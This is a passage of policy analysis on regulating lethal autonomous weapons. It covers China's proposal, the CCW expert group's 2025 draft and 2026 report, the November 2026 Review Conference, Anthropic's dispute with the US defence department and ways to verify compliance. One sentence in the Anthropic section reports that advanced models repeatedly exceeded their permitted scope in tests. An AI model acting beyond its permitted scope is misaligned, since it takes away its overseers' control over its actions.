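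| Weapon | Nobody can terminate it | Indiscriminate | Evolves | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Learning munition with a stop switch | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learning munition without a switch that attacks only military vehicles | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Learning munition without a switch that attacks anyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four weapons are lethal and, at least arguably, fully autonomous. China does not specify how long the stop switch must work or whether the operator must be able to see the target, so the munition might be exempt even if its radio link fails a minute after launch.

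The law of war prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so using any weapon with all five characteristics would already be illegal. A new ban could go further by prohibiting states from making or transferring such weapons.

China justifies its approach by arguing that a weapon can be autonomous in some stages of an attack without being indiscriminate, so a general ban might weaken countries' legitimate defence and even their right to use the technology peacefully. It also argues that autonomy helps weapons adapt to complex surroundings and survive in battle. Because much of the technology has civilian uses, China expects that a broader discussion would produce more disagreement and make any result less likely.

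These are good reasons not to ban a weapon for having just one of the characteristics. A ban based on lethality alone, for example, would cover every missile. But states could ban lethal, fully autonomous weapons that have any one of the other three characteristics. That ban would cover the learning munition with a stop switch. It would also cover the Harpy, which helps explain why states that own or want such weapons might prefer the narrower test.

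To be acceptable under China's proposal, a weapon must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it "at any time". The Harpy does not meet this standard either, so it is neither acceptable nor unacceptable. No weapon meets the standard if it is read literally, because people lose the ability to stop even a supervised munition some seconds before impact.

### The draft of December 2025

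The CCW expert group revised a draft by its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, from 2024 to 2026. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the version of 18 December 2025, combines prohibitions with recommended measures. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the law of war, and any use in which the weapon's effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as that law requires.

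For other uses, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through five measures. One is a responsible chain of command in which a person assesses the legal obligations. The other four directly affect what happens once nobody can intervene.

| Measure | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated effects | The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and number of attacks | How large the limits may be, and what "adequately" means |
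| Mission parameters | The system cannot significantly modify them without human intervention, including by learning in real time | Which changes are significant |
| Deactivation | People can deactivate the weapon in time, and/or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself | Whether any person can stop an attack |
| Perimeter | The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects | The size of the perimeter |

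The measure on anticipated effects includes all four preset limits but sets no figures for them. Suppose a commander sends out 100 munitions and expects an average of 0.1 wrongful attacks from each. He can predict the total, about ten, quite accurately, but not which people or vehicles will be wrongly hit. If a reliable estimate of the total is enough, the measure allows this mission. Requiring the expected harm to be acceptable as well, as the law of war does, would give more protection.

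A defined perimeter can still enclose a very large area. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile might have had to search 2,400 square kilometres for a ship that had been moving for half an hour, and planners could have drawn the boundary of this area on a map in advance.

The term "military objects" may matter more than the perimeter. The law of war normally uses "military objectives", which include soldiers. If the negotiators chose "objects" deliberately, the measure would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking things rather than people, which is close to what the ICRC wants. If they meant "objectives", it adds little to existing law.

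### What "significantly" permits

Without a word like "significantly", the draft would prohibit harmless changes, such as extending a search by a minute because of a headwind. But the word also allows changes that could kill people. If a munition extends a square search area of 100 square kilometres outward by 100 metres on each side, the area grows by only 4 percent. That may seem insignificant, but the added area could contain a hospital.

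Small changes can also add up. A munition that enlarges its area by 2 percent 20 times ends up with an area 49 percent larger (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49). The draft does not specify whether to compare each change with the previous version or with the one the commander approved. The approved version is the better baseline because it is the only one a person has checked.

It is also unclear what counts as a mission parameter. The munition that learned to expect enemy radars near the edge of its box began attacking on weaker signals, but its area, target type and threshold stayed the same, so a designer could argue that no parameter had changed. A stricter measure would prohibit the weapon from widening its target type, area, duration or number of attacks by any amount, and would treat a lower standard of evidence as a wider target type. The word "significantly" could then apply to all other changes.

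### What "and/or" permits

A state satisfies the deactivation measure if people can deactivate the weapon in time or if the weapon can destroy or disable itself. A state could therefore satisfy it with a weapon that no one can recall but that can destroy itself.

The munition described earlier has no communications link and searches a road from noon until six. If it destroys itself at six, it satisfies the measure, even if it hits the refugees at four. Self-destruct mechanisms come from the rules on mines, where the main worry is that a weapon will remain dangerous for years. They limit how long the danger lasts, but they don't prevent an attack before they operate.

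A weapon that relies on deactivation may not be much safer. The draft requires deactivation to be "timely" but does not specify what it must be in time for. An order that takes ten seconds to arrive could stop a munition that is still searching, but not one that is five seconds from impact. The measure could instead require that when a person notices a problem by a stated time, an order to deactivate takes effect before impact. It could also require that the operator have enough information to notice a problem.

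Replacing "and/or" with "and" would be simpler but exclude every weapon without a link, including some that are safe because of where people use them. A compromise could require both safeguards where a link is feasible, and otherwise allow only short missions in areas where civilians are very unlikely to appear.

The draft may protect the refugees best by prohibiting effects that nobody can anticipate and limit. A 26 percent chance that civilians will use the road before six is a strong reason to consider the launch unlawful. However, whether the prohibition applies depends on what the commander could know at noon. If the launch was reasonable then, these measures do not guarantee that anyone can stop the attack at four.

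### What survived in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report is not binding. Its paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its human operator. The December draft had required a "functionally integrated" combination.

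The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording may cover much more than the old wording. A sensor that could pass data to a weapon might count as part of it and need a legal review, even if the weapon can operate without the sensor. The Chair said the new wording meant the same as the old.

According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the Chair said shortly before the adoption that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A Patriot battery would therefore presumably count even while its crew approve every shot, because it also has an automatic mode. Whether a person can stop the attack does not affect the characterisation.

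The Chair also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that people have identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon that picks its own targets from a class is covered, but one sent against a specific group apparently is not. This exception might include the earlier example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that had scattered before the drones arrived. People had identified the formation, but the software would have to work out which tanks had belonged to it.

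The table compares the December draft with what participants and observers have reported about the final text.

| December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|
| Prohibits using weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Keeps restrictions on such weapons |
| Tells states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer them | Deleted |
| Requires human judgement and control | Kept |
| Aims at compliance with international law, "in particular" the law of war | Covers only the law of war, according to Human Rights Watch |
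| Asks for due regard for ethical considerations | Deleted |
| Applies the rules to design and development as well as use | References to design and development deleted |
| Limits target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Probably kept in some form |
| Prevents the system from significantly modifying mission parameters | Apparently kept, probably with "material" as the test |
| Asks for timely deactivation and/or self-destruct | Not mentioned in these accounts |
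| Asks for a defined perimeter and military objects only | Not mentioned in these accounts |
| Asks for legal reviews and accountability | Kept |

The evidence is strongest for the deletions. Human Rights Watch lists most of them in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The organisation campaigns for a treaty, but several delegations confirmed that the paragraph on making and transferring weapons was removed.

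The Chair explained the deletion on 3 September, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. He therefore removed the whole paragraph and left the subject for possible future negotiations. His reasoning is understandable, but the text no longer includes a rule against states building or selling a weapon they could never lawfully use.

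Human Rights Watch also objects to the removal of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft did not contain these words either, so the negotiators must have added them in 2026 and then removed them.

There is less evidence about the four measures. On 3 September the Chair said one provision essentially used the language of the group's 2023 report, which had already recommended limits on targets, duration, area and scale. He also said that "material" had replaced vaguer terms such as "substantially" throughout the text, including in paragraph 37D. This seems to be the paragraph on mission parameters, which had been renumbered 36D by the next evening. "Material" is a more familiar legal term than "significantly", but someone still has to decide whether enlarging a search area by 4 percent is material.

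None of these accounts mentions deactivation or the perimeter, so they do not show whether either measure stayed in the text. If the deactivation measure stayed with the "and/or" wording, a weapon that no one can recall could still satisfy it, and the text would be weaker still without the measure.

Austria complained about the late changes the following week, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations, which he did not name, had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Austria still considered the agreement a solid basis for negotiating a treaty, and warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining disputes.

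### Turkey's reading of the limit on adaptation

A few hours before the adoption, Turkey put on record its view that paragraph 36D still lets a weapon act autonomously, for example to navigate or protect itself, as long as it stays within mission parameters that a person has authorised. It added that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

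This reading is reasonable for navigation. A munition that flies around a storm or finds its position without satellite signals has not changed its mission, so requiring human approval for those adjustments would be pointless.

Self-protection is more difficult because it could mean turning away from an incoming missile or attacking the radar that guided it. If the commander authorised attacks only on trucks, a munition that attacked the radar would be adding a target type. Turkey's condition would exclude this if the authorised parameters specify the target type.

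Under this reading, the effect of the limit on adaptation depends on how broad those parameters are. A commander might authorise a munition to attack enemy vehicles within 100 kilometres and to revise its description of them as it learns. Any revision would then fall within the authorised parameters, and the limit would have almost no effect. To prevent this, a rule would have to require parameters narrow enough for tests and legal reviews to cover everything they allow.

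Turkey's statement does not bind other states, but it shows how a government could accept the text and still deploy weapons that adapt considerably. Turkey's delegate also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews. The result could be a binding protocol or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

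The mandate goes further than the previous one, which was limited to "elements" of a possible instrument. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block the result.

Support for a treaty grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's parties. Halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). These campaigners did not always count answers to the same question, but the increase is too large to be explained by that alone.

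Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations before the conference. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

The United States holds that existing law is enough and has its own policy, Directive 3000.09. Russia also sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate said in September that human control is important for complying with the law of war, but that each state should decide what form it takes. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. That may be true of well-tested weapons used in suitable places, but it is not an argument against rules requiring such testing and defining such places.

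The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations, and the ICRC urged states to act on it. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year negotiating mandate.

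The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They could then write "and" instead of "and/or" without the agreement of Russia or the United States. But the treaty would not bind countries that refused to join, probably including several of the main developers of autonomous weapons. Those countries might join a CCW protocol, but its rules would probably be weaker.

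### Anthropic and the US defence department

In early 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude language models, refused to let the Department of Defense use them in fully autonomous weapons. The department, which wanted permission for every lawful use, responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

The two sides disagreed less about human control than about who should have the power to set the limit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but he objected that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The department said it did not want to use AI in weapons that operate without human involvement.

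The department had a fair point that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, since a company answers to its owners. But allowing every lawful use does little to ensure human control, because no treaty specifically prohibits autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 permits them if they pass the required reviews. The government could also change the directive without asking the company.

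Anthropic's argument about reliability seems right, given that advanced models repeatedly exceeded their permitted scope in tests in 2026. But a contract is a weak way to guarantee human control over weapons, because it covers only one supplier and a military can buy a model from another. The supplier may also be unable to see what its model does on a classified network, and would then have to trust the customer to keep the agreement.

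### Checking compliance

States that sign a treaty would have a similar problem. The CCW has no inspectorate, and the December draft left most of the checking to each state, which would review its own weapons, investigate its own incidents and exchange information about legal reviews voluntarily. Turkey insisted that nothing in the final report requires anyone to share source code or training data.

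Autonomous weapons are harder to inspect than many other arms because the difference that matters may be in the software. Two munitions can have the same engine, camera and warhead even if only one of them needs a person's approval to attack. A technician might convert one into the other by changing a setting.

| Rule | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum duration | Fuel or battery capacity | A shorter limit that exists only in software |
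| Number of attacks | Warheads on each weapon | How many weapons an army launches together |
| Self-destruct | Tests of a random sample | Failures in conditions that the tests left out |
| Timely deactivation | A trial in which an operator stops an attack | Jamming, poor pictures or one operator with too many weapons |
| No significant modification | The software before and after a flight | What a munition learned before it exploded |
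| Human approval of each attack | Records of the operator's decisions | False or missing records |

Random inspections work well if the forbidden feature is hard to add later. Suppose 1 percent of an army's 10,000 munitions contain forbidden software. Inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But the army could install the forbidden software after the inspectors leave. Replacing a fuel tank or a self-destruct mechanism in thousands of munitions takes much longer than installing software and is harder to hide.

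Inspectors could also use records of attacks. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two members of ICRAC, proposed a way to do this without revealing military secrets. In outline, it works like this:

1. The military records what the operator saw and ordered during an attack, and keeps the record secret.
2. A computer calculates a short code, called a hash, from the record. Any change to the record would almost certainly produce a different code.
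3. The military sends the code to an international body soon after the attack.
4. If someone later questions the attack, the military shows the record to inspectors, who recalculate the code and compare it.

The comparison shows whether anyone has altered the record since the military submitted the code, but not whether the record was true in the first place. A military could also try to hide an attack by submitting no code for it. If investigators then found a weapon's wreckage but no matching code, they would at least have grounds for suspicion.

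Even genuine records may not show that the operator had meaningful control. A log might show that a person approved 200 targets in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each. Inspectors would also need to know what was on the screen and how often the operator rejected a target. If the operator never rejected one, the software may have been excellent, or the operator may have been approving targets without checking them.

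Wreckage alone can show that a weapon could select a target, but usually not whether a person selected the target in that attack. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, for example, contained a computer and software that seemed able to recognise objects. A characterisation based on capability, like the one states adopted in September, is therefore easier to verify.

Poor verification does not rule out a treaty. States banned blinding lasers without an inspection system, although they gave up little of military value. An autonomous weapon that still works when its communications link fails has much more military value, so the temptation to cheat would be greater. Negotiators should therefore rely as far as possible on limits that inspectors can measure in the hardware, such as fuel capacity, which restricts how long a munition can search for targets whatever its software allows.
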